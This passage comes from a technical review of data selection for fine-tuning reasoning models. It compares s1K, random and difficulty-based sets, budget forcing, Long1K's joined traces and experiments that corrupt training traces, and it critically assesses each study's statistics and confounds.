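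By that standard, random and diverse selection are both worse than s1K on AIME24. But the evidence against random selection is weaker than it looks. The model trained on the random set solved four fewer problems than the s1K model, and its interval matches the case where the s1K model solved every problem the other did, plus four more. In each draw, the number of times those four problems appear follows a binomial distribution with 30 trials and probability 4/30. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 1 and 8, or 3.3 and 26.7 points. If the two models were equally good, four disagreements would all favor the same model one time in eight. The diverse set trails by seven problems, and its interval fits seven disagreements that all favor the same model, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

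The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model on a single random set, and a model trained on another random set might have solved several more or fewer problems. They also found that scores could change significantly between evaluation runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can alter one token thousands of tokens into a trace and lead to a different answer.

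Selection makes little difference on MATH500, where the scores are more precise. A thousand randomly chosen traces raised the base model's score by 6.6 points, almost three quarters of the 9.0-point gain from s1K. On GPQA Diamond, every interval includes zero.

The comparison with all 59,000 examples is the best evidence for small datasets. On AIME24, the full pool could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better, an interval too wide to conclude much from. On MATH500, the interval rules out a difference of more than about 2.6 points either way. Using the full pool took roughly 56 times as much computing.

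Training on old AIME problems may explain part of s1K's lead over the random set on AIME24, as it may for LIMO's Advanced-500. These problems make up 1.5% of the pool, so a random draw of 1,000 would include about 15. s1K probably contains far more, because it admitted every one that Gemini solved at that stage. The lead is 13 points on AIME24 but only 2 on MATH500, which would fit this explanation. However, no ablation tests it by removing the 384 hand-picked questions.

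### The missing test of difficulty

Muennighoff and colleagues label the longest-trace set "Only Difficulty", but trace length was only one of their two indicators of difficulty. The other was whether the Qwen models failed the question, and no ablation tests that filter alone. A suitable test would compare training on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the 24,496 that both models failed with training on 1,000 drawn from the 51,581. The s1 results indicate that choosing the longest traces is not enough, but they leave open whether choosing problems the base model cannot solve helps.

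Another experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues suggests why the longest traces did poorly. They had s1-32B, the model trained on s1K, answer each AIME24 problem repeatedly until its thinking stayed under a set limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, which matches the link between long responses and wrong answers on the MATH dataset. They suggest that short attempts tend to be on the right track from the start. The 1,000 longest traces therefore probably include many in which Gemini began with a wrong approach.

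Other researchers also use trace length as a stand-in for difficulty. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) describes an experiment on the LIMO-v2 data with traces from four models. Training on the 4,000 longest traces worked better than training on the 4,000 shortest, and the paper takes this as confirmation that challenging examples are more informative. But all of LIMO's problems had already passed a strict difficulty filter, and the four models probably differ in how much they write, so the experiment is better evidence about long traces than about hard problems.

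Careful selection may not be needed at all. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a study of distillation for general reasoning, found that 1,000 randomly chosen examples from its own pool matched s1K and outperformed LIMO. This agrees with Huang and Guo's result for random OpenThoughts examples. It doesn't contradict the s1 ablation, because the random examples in that ablation came from a different pool, with Gemini as the teacher. Selection may matter more when the pool or the teacher is weaker.

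### Budget forcing

s1-32B's best scores depend on an intervention while the model is answering, which Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing. A reasoning model normally ends its thinking by writing a special marker and then gives its answer. To shorten the thinking, the researchers insert the marker themselves once the model reaches a token limit. To lengthen it, they suppress the marker when the model tries to write it and append the word "Wait" instead. The model then continues from there, often by checking its work.

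Without lengthening its reasoning, the model scored 50.0% on AIME24. Suppressing the marker twice raised the score to 53.3%, and the best reported score is 56.7%. Further suppression stopped helping at around six times, when the model tended to fall into repetitive loops. The gain from 50% to 57% is two problems, and it is probably slightly optimistic because it comes from near the top of a curve measured on AIME24 itself. Fine-tuning produced a much larger gain, 23 points over the base model.

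The choice of word made little difference. With two suppressions, "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left the AIME24 score at 50.0%, one problem behind "Wait", and all three words gave 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Appending nothing was worse and lowered the MATH500 score from 93.0% to 90.2%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried telling the model how long to think. Specifying a number of tokens worked poorly because the model could not count them reliably, even after training for it. When given a number of steps, the model wrote longer steps if it had few and shorter steps if it had many, so the total length stayed about the same. Budget forcing was the only method that both kept to the limit and reached 56.7%.

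The s1 paper also concludes that thinking longer in sequence beats a majority vote over many parallel answers. The comparison is uneven because the parallel answers came from the base model and the sequential ones from s1-32B. When applied to s1-32B itself, one parallel method, a tree search guided by a reward model, scaled better than sequential thinking.

Later work has mostly been unfavourable to the lengthening half of the method:

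- *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and dropped with the fifth, and that the answer often stayed the same after the word.
- *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy did not rise steadily with the minimum length of thinking on any model or dataset tested, and that several parallel attempts consistently did better.
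- In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing models distilled from R1 to continue lowered accuracy in almost every case. The paper's explanation is that these models already check their work, and the extra push leads them to second-guess correct steps.
- *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning with a fixed thinking budget. Appending "Wait" made it spend more tokens without restoring any gain from longer thinking.

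As expected, cutting the last few thousand tokens of a model's reasoning usually lowers its accuracy, which produces a rising curve of accuracy against thinking time. But as *It's Not That Simple* points out, extra computation is meant to improve on what the model does unaided.

### s1.1: the same questions with a different teacher

In February 2025 the s1 team released s1.1, which keeps the 1,000 questions but replaces Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 traces reach the right answer 63.0% of the time. *AIR* describes the new traces as generally more extensive. In their code notes, the team (simplescaling, 2025) recommend a length setting of 20,000 tokens for s1.1 to keep training within the GPUs' memory.

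The simplescaling release card gives the following scores. Both s1 models used budget forcing, with "Wait" appended up to four times. The last column gives the scores of a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Test | s1-32B (1,000 Gemini traces) | s1.1-32B (1,000 R1 traces) | R1-Distill-32B (800,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025, first exam | 26.7 | 60.0 | 46.1 |
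| MATH500 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6 | 63.6 | 62.1 |

The two s1 models were trained on the same questions, so the difference between them comes from the traces. It is zero on AIME24 and 33 points on the 2025 exam. That exam has only 15 problems, so the gain is five problems, about twice the standard error for two independent runs. The gains on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond are smaller but in the same direction. These results suggest the teacher matters at least as much as the fine details of problem selection, although R1's traces differ from Gemini's in length, style and correctness all at once.

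The comparison with R1-Distill-32B helps address whether 1,000 examples can match 800,000, a question Muennighoff and colleagues had left open. With help from budget forcing, s1.1 scored higher on three of the four tests, but it solved about five fewer problems on AIME24. Scores from different reports are only roughly comparable. For example, the card lists 40.0% for o1-preview on AIME24, whereas the s1 paper lists 44.6%.

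### What the training cost

Fine-tuning on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 394 GPU-hours for the full pool. Tim Kellogg's blog post *S1: The $6 R1 Competitor?* (2025) put the cost of the s1K run at about $6, which implies renting an H100 for less than a dollar an hour. According to SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025), one of the researchers estimated about $20. All of these figures are reasonable for a single training run, depending on the rental price.

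The claim that s1 was "developed for under $50" is wrong because it leaves out the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model the run started from, which cost vastly more. Kellogg's post also credits the reasoning traces to Qwen2.5, when they came from Google's Gemini, the other large contribution. The text of Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* is more careful than its headline, noting that s1 "piggybacked" on Gemini's training and that nobody could train such a model from scratch for that sum.

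Selecting the 1,000 examples also cost far more than training on them. Gemini wrote traces for the whole pool, including about 58 that the final run did not use for every one in s1K. Two Qwen models answered more than 50,000 questions each, and Claude graded the answers. The 7 GPU-hours of training exclude this work and the ablations, which took about 415 GPU-hours for the four alternative sets, or roughly $1,200 at the hourly rate implied by the $20 estimate. Anyone who reuses s1K avoids these costs, but a group that wants an equivalent set for another subject would have to pay most of them again.

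The s1 abstract reports that s1-32B beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics, but this is a relative figure. On AIME24, s1-32B scored 56.7% and o1-preview 44.6%, a difference of fewer than four problems. On GPQA Diamond, s1-32B scored well below o1-preview, with 59.6% against 73.3%.

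## Long1K: easy problems with long traces against hard problems

LIMO and s1 did not separate the effects of problem difficulty and trace length. In LIMO's difficulty ablation, the harder training sets also had longer solutions, and s1's set of longest traces probably contained many failed attempts. Shen, Huang and colleagues (March 2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*. They concluded that trace length drives most of the improvement, and that hard problems help mainly because they produce long traces.

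Shen and colleagues' practical motive was that very long traces are scarce. By their count, only 7.34% of LIMO's training examples and 2.35% of those for Sky-T1-32B-Preview, another early distilled model, have traces longer than 15,000 tokens. If length is what counts, researchers can make long traces by joining easy problems together, and Shen and colleagues built their Long1K dataset this way.

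### Easy and hard problems with traces of similar length

Shen and colleagues ran two experiments, each on both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each experiment compared an easy and a hard training set with the same number of examples and similar trace lengths.

For one pair, the researchers extracted topics from several mathematics collections and combined them into new problems. An easy problem had several simple parts. In one example, the side lengths of a pentagon multiply to 1, and the solver must find its maximum area under a condition and the number of possible sets of whole-number sides. A hard problem combined several topics in a single question. One gives a box whose dimensions are three different means of two numbers, and the solver must find the angles θ for which a rotation matrix satisfies "the condition that the quadratic equation has no real roots".

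For the other pair, they joined two unrelated problems into one prompt and compared the result with a single hard problem. In one joined example, the first problem is how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses, and the second is how many hot dogs remain after packing 25,197,624 of them into packs of four. The hard example is a physics problem about the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip.

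On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after training on multi-part easy problems and 10% after training on composite hard ones. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% both with joined easy problems and with single hard ones. Shen and colleagues describe the other results as similar or slightly better for the easy sets.

These results are too noisy to show that difficulty doesn't matter. The gap between 13.3% and 10% is one problem out of 30. Even with Shen and colleagues' average over five trials, the difference between two models that score 33% has a standard error of about 5 points. Two identical scores are therefore compatible with a true difference of 7 points, which is one reading of the effect that Ye and colleagues found for difficulty in LIMO. The five trials may also not have reduced the noise much, because the four scores above all correspond to whole numbers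 of problems, and an average of five varying trials would do so only about one time in five.

The scores are also low. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on either set let it solve about two more problems, while LIMO reached 57.1% from the same starting point. Shen and colleagues trained much more lightly than LIMO did, running three epochs instead of 15 and using LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If the model learned little from either set, a tie between them is weak evidence about which kind of problem is better for training.

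It is also unclear how hard the hard problems were, since Shen and colleagues report no pass rates for either set. The rotation-matrix problem never identifies its quadratic equation. If the equation is the matrix's characteristic equation, λ² − 2λ cos θ + 1 = 0, it has no real roots unless sin θ = 0, and the box is irrelevant. A teacher model might write thousands of tokens just trying to work out the question, so the trace could be long without the mathematics being deep.

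### Eight times the length, eight times the tokens

Shen and colleagues next varied trace length directly. They sorted problems of the same nominal difficulty into four groups, with traces of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 300 examples from each group. Accuracy rose steadily with length, and the table compares the shortest and longest groups.

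| | 1,500-token traces | 12,000-token traces |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per epoch | 0.45 million | 3.6 million |
| MATH500 | 87.6% | nearly 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.9% | over 63% |
| Average length of correct responses (MATH500) | 2,148 tokens | 4,716 tokens |
| Average length of wrong responses (MATH500) | 8,247 tokens | 15,695 tokens |
| Share of "but" and "wait" in wrong responses | 8.8% | 2.1% |

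The gain on MATH500 is about 27 problems, too many to attribute to chance. That is roughly 1.8 points for each doubling of trace length, compared with about 2 points on GPQA Diamond. Shen and colleagues call this a scaling law, though the evidence comes from four trace lengths and one base model.

The main difficulty is the difference in training tokens in the first row. Every run had 300 examples and so the same number of updates, but the longest traces gave the model eight times as many tokens as the shortest. Either the length of each trace or the total amount of text could explain the gain. Training on 2,400 traces of 1,500 tokens, also 3.6 million tokens in total, would separate the two explanations, but Shen and colleagues did not include that run.

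Difficulty may not have been constant either, because the four groups contain different problems. If a teacher needs 12,000 tokens for one problem and 1,500 for another, the first is probably harder for the teacher, even if both have the same difficulty label. *Select2Reason* (2025) compared training on the longest, middle and shortest traces in a pool and found that the gains rose with length, but it has the same limitation because each group came from different problems.

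The word counts are more informative. When the model trained on short traces failed a problem, "but" and "wait" made up almost 9% of its words, compared with about 2% when it succeeded. The model trained on long traces used them at about the same rate either way. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of more structured reasoning. The model trained on short traces may instead have got stuck in loops of second-guessing, because 300 short examples had taught it little about how to continue after 5,000 tokens.

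### How Long1K joins problems

Long1K has 1,000 examples, 800 of which are about 32,000 tokens long. Shen and colleagues made each of these by picking two mathematics problems at random from OpenThoughts-114k, whose traces come from DeepSeek-R1. They put both problem statements in the prompt, then joined the two traces in the reasoning part of the response and the two solutions after it. They varied the connecting phrases so that the model would not depend on particular wording. The other 200 examples are single problems from s1.1, included to keep the model from overfitting to joined questions.

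Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on this set scored 95.6% on MATH500 and 71.1% on GPQA Diamond. Its MATH500 score matches the July LIMO model's and is one problem better than s1.1's. Its GPQA Diamond score is more impressive, about 15 questions better than s1.1's.

However, these scores are hard to attribute to length. The 800 joined examples contain about 25.6 million tokens, the same amount as about 17,000 traces of 1,500 tokens. Joining two traces also doesn't create a longer line of reasoning. The training loss is a sum over tokens, so a joined pair contributes nearly the same terms as its two traces would separately. The main differences are that the second trace follows an unrelated one, and that the model learns to write a connecting phrase where it would otherwise learn to stop.

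This also changes how to read the earlier comparison between joined easy problems and single hard ones. If training on two short traces works as well as training on one trace twice as long, the total number of tokens fits the result better than the length of each trace.

Long1K's length target probably favours hard problems too, despite the random selection. For two traces to total 32,000 tokens, at least one must have about 16,000 or more. Such traces are rare, and R1 tends to write them for problems it finds difficult. The traces in OpenThoughts-114k were also checked for accuracy, so these long traces mostly reach the right answer. That may explain why Long1K did well when the 1,000 longest traces in the s1 pool did not.

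The natural control would be to train on the same traces without joining them, using the same number of tokens. The closest available comparison is Huang and Guo's run on 1,000 random OpenThoughts examples, which Long1K beats by four problems on MATH500 and about nine on GPQA. The teachers and training settings also differed, so joining the traces probably contributed little.

### Tests that hold length or the problem fixed

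A few months later, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia ran a better-controlled experiment in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has no instruction tuning, on 50 traces at a time. Their teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, had attempted each of 50 competition problems 512 times, which gave them a precise pass rate for every problem and many correct solutions of different lengths to choose from. They tested on 256 contest problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each.

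To test the effect of difficulty, they took ten problems from each of three pass-rate bands and five correct solutions to each problem, keeping the average solution length roughly equal across the bands. To test the effect of length, they kept all 50 problems and changed only which correct solution they used. The table gives the average accuracy of single attempts and the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64 attempts.

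| Training set (50 traces) | Average tokens | Single attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (pass rate below 30%) | 3,334 | 19.4% | 35.9% |
| Medium problems (30% to 70%) | 3,822 | 21.0% | 34.4% |
| Easy problems (above 70%) | 3,320 | 21.2% | 31.6% |
| All 50 problems, shortest traces | 2,421 | 19.7% | 27.0% |
| All 50 problems | 4,008 | 21.8% | 34.0% |
| All 50 problems | 6,049 | 23.3% | 34.8% |
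| All 50 problems, longest traces | 7,898 | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Training on the easy problems gave slightly higher single-attempt accuracy than training on the hard ones, but under majority voting the hard set scored 4.3 points higher, a difference of 11 test problems. Du and colleagues treat the three sets as equivalent, which seems fair given that each is built from ten problems. In another comparison, changing only the number of distinct problems behind the 50 traces changed single-attempt accuracy by 1.9 points, about as much as difficulty did.

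Trace length had a larger effect than problem difficulty. Lengthening the traces from 2,421 to 7,898 tokens on the same problems raised majority-vote accuracy by 10 points, although single-attempt accuracy peaked at about 6,000 tokens. This supports Shen and colleagues' ranking of length above difficulty better than their own experiments do. But it doesn't separate the effect of trace length from that of total tokens, because the set with the longest traces has more than three times as much text as the set with the shortest.

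The same study also shows that neither length nor token count is enough. Former competitors wrote detailed solutions to the 50 problems, in four successive versions averaging 2,700 to 3,200 tokens. In the last three, they tried more and more deliberately to set out the process of discovery. Models trained on these solutions scored between 3.9% and 5.5% on single attempts, compared with 19.3% for a model trained on QwQ's traces of similar length for the same problems. Since the problems were identical and the lengths similar, something else in QwQ's traces must account for most of the gap. Du and colleagues suspect that the consistent style of a single teacher is part of the explanation.

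Compressing traces is another way to change length without changing the problem. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), two teachers each wrote about 283,000 correct traces, and two other models rewrote them at 9% to 21% of their original length. In all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method, students trained on the full traces were 2 to 8 points more accurate than those trained on the better compressed version. But every run lasted one epoch, so the compressed runs had only 12% to 30% as many training tokens. Shen and colleagues' length experiment has the same confound.

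Griot and colleagues partly addressed this with a control that truncated each full trace to the token count of its more heavily compressed version. Students trained on the compressed traces usually did as well as or better than those trained on the truncated ones, so content matters at a fixed token count. Most of the study's questions are multiple-choice, and many are medical, so the size of the effects may not carry over to competition mathematics.

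*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) tests the effect of content while keeping the token count fixed. In its training data, a summary of the outcome follows each attempt at a step. A control version replaced the text of every summary with a repeated mask symbol, which left the length and computing cost unchanged. Both versions beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the one with real summaries gained more.

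Evidence from related training methods is mixed. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the traces itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found no significant difference between easier and harder problems when a cap made nearly all responses equally long. It also found that results on a hard problem improved as the cap rose from 1,024 to 7,168 tokens. But harder problems also taught the student more kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, so their value may not come entirely from length.

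Longer traces can also hurt. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students learned to wander when their training traces kept branching into new approaches without following any of them far. Removing the traces with the most branching improved results across benchmarks. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that small models repeated themselves more when trained on the longer R1 traces of s1.1 than on s1's shorter Gemini traces. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the R1 traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers.

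### When longer reasoning helps at test time

Training on longer traces makes a model write longer responses. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, traces eight times as long roughly doubled response length. Part of the benefit of long traces should therefore depend on whether thinking longer helps the model on the test problems, which several 2026 studies measured.

*To Think or Not to Think* sampled many responses to each question from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared each response's length with the average length of the correct responses to the same question. Length clearly mattered only for questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest near the average length of a correct response or slightly below it, and fell as responses got shorter or longer. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length,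 and stayed low on the hardest ones however long the response was.

This may explain why the 7-billion-parameter model showed so little difference in Shen and colleagues' paired experiments. There are probably few AIME24 problems that a model scoring 10% solves only some of the time, so neither longer traces nor harder problems could help much.

Directly rewarding length did not work either. In the same study, reinforcement learning with a bonus for longer responses made them longer, but later in training the extra length coincided with more repetition.

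Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing to hold s1-32B and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to between 500 and 16,000 thinking tokens. On the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. s1-32B followed the same pattern with lower accuracy. The returns clearly diminish, but the distilled model's final drop is about half a problem. The best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest MATH500 problems to 7,500 for the hardest. This doesn't contradict the Qwen3 result, since these larger models probably solve the hardest MATH500 problems some of the time.

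Zhou and colleagues also counted how often extra thinking turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, and concluded that beyond about 7,000 tokens the R1 model lost more correct answers than it gained. The counts cannot be right as described, because they include 142 gains and 31 losses between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. That is a net gain of 111 correct answers on a test of 60 problems, each answered once at every token budget. The 7,000-token threshold is therefore unreliable, though the flattening accuracy curve doesn't depend on it.

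In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues' conclusion alongside another group's finding that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. That group found that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model ability. If so, the longest possible traces would suit weak models on hard tasks, provided that the models can follow them without falling into repetition.

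*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by comparing, for 25 models, short and long responses in which the same model followed the same plan. Extra tokens made almost no difference for reasoning models trained independently, but they helped the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, as well as non-reasoning models on grade-school arithmetic. In those cases, a blind analysis attributed the gain to checking steps in the longer responses. Adding filler of the same length recovered none of the benefit.

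## Corrupted traces: what a model learns from a long demonstration

Length cannot be all that matters in a training trace, since human solutions about as long as QwQ's taught a model very little. One way to find out what else matters is to damage a single feature of the traces, fine-tune a model on them and measure how far accuracy falls. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *RIDE*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They concluded that the logical order of the steps matters far more than whether each step is right.

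Before corrupting any traces, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics and coding traces from DeepSeek-R1. The model's AIME24 score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% and its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 90.8%. LoRA, which here updated fewer than 5% of the parameters, did about as well as full fine-tuning. Earlier research had found LoRA much weaker when a model must absorb new knowledge, so Li and colleagues took the similar results as a sign that the model was learning a way of working rather than new knowledge.

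### Altered digits and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean how the steps of a trace follow from one another, including the points where the writer checks a result, drops an approach or returns to an earlier idea. They use "content" to mean what a step contains, such as its numbers and wording.

A short made-up solution shows the difference. The problem is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 2 when divided by 5.

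| Original | Digits altered | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. | Numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. | Wait, I skipped 3. It leaves 3 when divided by 5, so it fails too. |
| Try 10. It leaves 0 when divided by 5, so it fails. | Try 10. It leaves 0 when divided by 5, so it fails. | Check: 17 = 2 × 7 + 3. The answer is 17. |
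| Wait, I skipped 3. It leaves 3 when divided by 5, so it fails too. | Wait, I skipped 3. It leaves 3 when divided by 5, so it fails too. | Numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. |
| Try 17. It is 3 × 5 + 2, so it leaves 2. | Try 17. It is **8** × 5 + 2, so it leaves 2. | Try 17. It is 3 × 5 + 2, so it leaves 2. |
| Check: 17 = 2 × 7 + 3. The answer is 17. | Check: 17 = 2 × **9** + 3. The answer is 17. | Try 10. It leaves 0 when divided by 5, so it fails. |

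The middle column contains two false equations, but a model trained on it still practises listing candidates, testing them, going back for one it missed and checking the result. Every sentence in the right-hand column is true, but a model trained on it practises correcting a mistake that hasn't been made, checking an answer before finding it, and continuing after the problem is solved.

Li and colleagues used 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. They replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "alternatively". To damage the structure, they used a language model to cut each trace into steps at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. They then shuffled some of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces. They left the solution that follows the reasoning intact.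 Another set contained the same number of QwQ traces with wrong answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The average also covers AMC23 and OlympiadBench, and the last column is the drop in that average compared with undamaged traces.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of four tests | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 | 12.1 |
| Undamaged | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 | |
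| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 | 3.2 |
| 20% of digits altered | 88.4 | 30.0 | 64.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% of digits altered | 87.6 | 36.7 | 64.2 | 2.1 |
| 70% of digits altered | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| All digits altered | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| 20% of keywords removed | 87.2 | 33.3 | 62.3 | 4.0 |
| 50% of keywords removed | 87.6 | 36.7 | 65.9 | 0.4 |
| All keywords removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 | 3.3 |
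| 33% of steps shuffled | 85.6 | 33.3 | 62.3 | 4.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 82.0 | 26.7 | 57.2 | 9.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| 33% of steps deleted | 88.2 | 23.3 | 62.3 | 4.0 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 84.2 | 26.7 | 53.5 | 12.8 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| 33% of steps replaced | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.7 | 2.6 |
| 67% of steps replaced | 81.8 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 14.3 |
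| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 | 21.8 |

Li and colleagues list the base model's average as 56.7 in their table, but the model's four scores average 54.2, the figure they use elsewhere in the paper.

Damaging most of the steps clearly does more harm than any change to the content short of randomising every digit. Shorter responses cannot fully explain this, because the model trained on fully shuffled traces wrote about 18,000 tokens per AIME24 problem, compared with 13,000 for the model trained on undamaged traces. It also used more checking words, and over 92% of its responses opened with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

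After training on undamaged traces, the model averaged 3,551 tokens per response on MATH500 and 13,088 on the harder AIME24. When every step in the training traces came from some other problem, its average stayed between about 5,100 and 5,400 tokens on all four tests. The model had apparently stopped adjusting its response length to the problem, perhaps because nothing in its training traces depended on the problem any more.

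### How well the content results hold up

The smaller differences in the table are mostly noise. AIME24 and AMC23 make up half of the average but have only 70 problems in total, and removing 20% of the keywords appears to hurt ten times as much as removing 50%. The undamaged run may also have been lucky. It scored 40.0% on AIME24, while QwQ-32B-Preview and a model that Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned on 17,000 QwQ traces each scored 33.3%. Damaging a third of the steps lowers the score by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as wrong answers or missing keywords do, so the case that structure matters more depends on the runs with heavier damage.

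The content of the traces has more than a minor effect. Fine-tuning on undamaged traces gained only 12.1 points over the base model, and altering 70% of the digits removed 4.3 of those points, more than a third of the gain. On MATH500, the same change removed 3.6 of the 4.4 points gained.

The collapse between 70% and 100% probably happens because the original digit remains the most likely one until every digit is random. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the original still appears 37% of the time and each of the other nine only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and usually writes the most likely digit will still get most digits right. At 100%, all digits are equally likely, and the model learns to write nonsense. Random errors therefore largely cancel out, so a model's tolerance of them is little evidence that it would tolerate systematic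 errors.

The wrong-answer comparison has a different flaw. QwQ presumably fails more often on harder problems, so the set with wrong answers is probably harder than the set with right ones. If training on harder problems helps, it would offset some of the harm from the wrong answers, and the full harm would be larger than 3.2 points.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found an even smaller loss from training on incorrect solutions, but their study has the same flaw. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems from a small Qwen model in non-thinking mode, which made the solutions shorter and more direct than R1's or QwQ's. They then trained separate students on the 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Across several student models, training on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the gain in mathematics that came from training on correct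 ones.

In a more informative check, they tested the students on their training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. If the model had mainly memorised its examples, it would have repeated the wrong answers.

### Wrong ideas do more harm than wrong digits

The final answer is a poor guide to how much sound reasoning a trace contains. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions with wrong final answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and judged that six had only minor problems. They also judged that four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

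They therefore also had the Gemma model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on different mixtures and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% |
| Correct, with 25% flawed throughout | 18% |
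| Correct, with 50% flawed throughout | 14% |
| All flawed throughout | 8% |

After training on fully flawed solutions, the model solved fewer problems than the 12% it had solved before. The solutions were ordinary short ones and the model was small, but the result limits what the digit experiment can show, because scattered slips harm a model less than consistently bad mathematics does.

Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The same Gemma student scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues point out that the puzzle needs an exact sequence of operations, so a solution with one bad step contains less worth copying.

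Models that start with no mathematical knowledge depend on content even more. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on synthetic grade-school problems. A model trained with each problem paired with a trace from an unrelated one solved 82% of test problems within the range of difficulty seen in training, while a model trained with no traces solved 88%. At 15 operations, the longest problems in training, the model trained on swapped traces solved 20% and the one trained on valid traces solved 99%. The short problems could evidently be solved without written steps, and on the long ones a trace helped only if it belonged to the problem. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do most of the arithmetic in its training traces, which may be why random digits harmed it so little.

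Adding the outward signs of careful reasoning doesn't help either. Du and colleagues took 4,953 solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that does not normally reason at length, and had it rewrite them to include either self-checks or a wrong attempt followed by its correction. Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions gave 11.1% to 12.4% accuracy on the paper's contest problems, about the same as the 11.5% from the originals. Fine-tuning on only 50 traces from QwQ gave 19.3%. The rewritten solutions were also less than half as long as QwQ's, so length may account for part of the gap.

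Removing mistakes can do damage too. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that deleting the steps with wrong calculations or derivations can break a trace's coherence, presumably because later steps refer back to them and a correction is hard to follow without the error it corrects.

### Choosing traces by how probable they are

Instead of judging traces by their features, one can score them with the student model, which takes little compute. The score is the average log probability the student gives to each token of a trace, or equivalently the negative of the training loss divided by the number of tokens. A high score means that the trace is similar to what the student would generate itself, and several selection methods are based on the assumption that such traces are easier to learn from.

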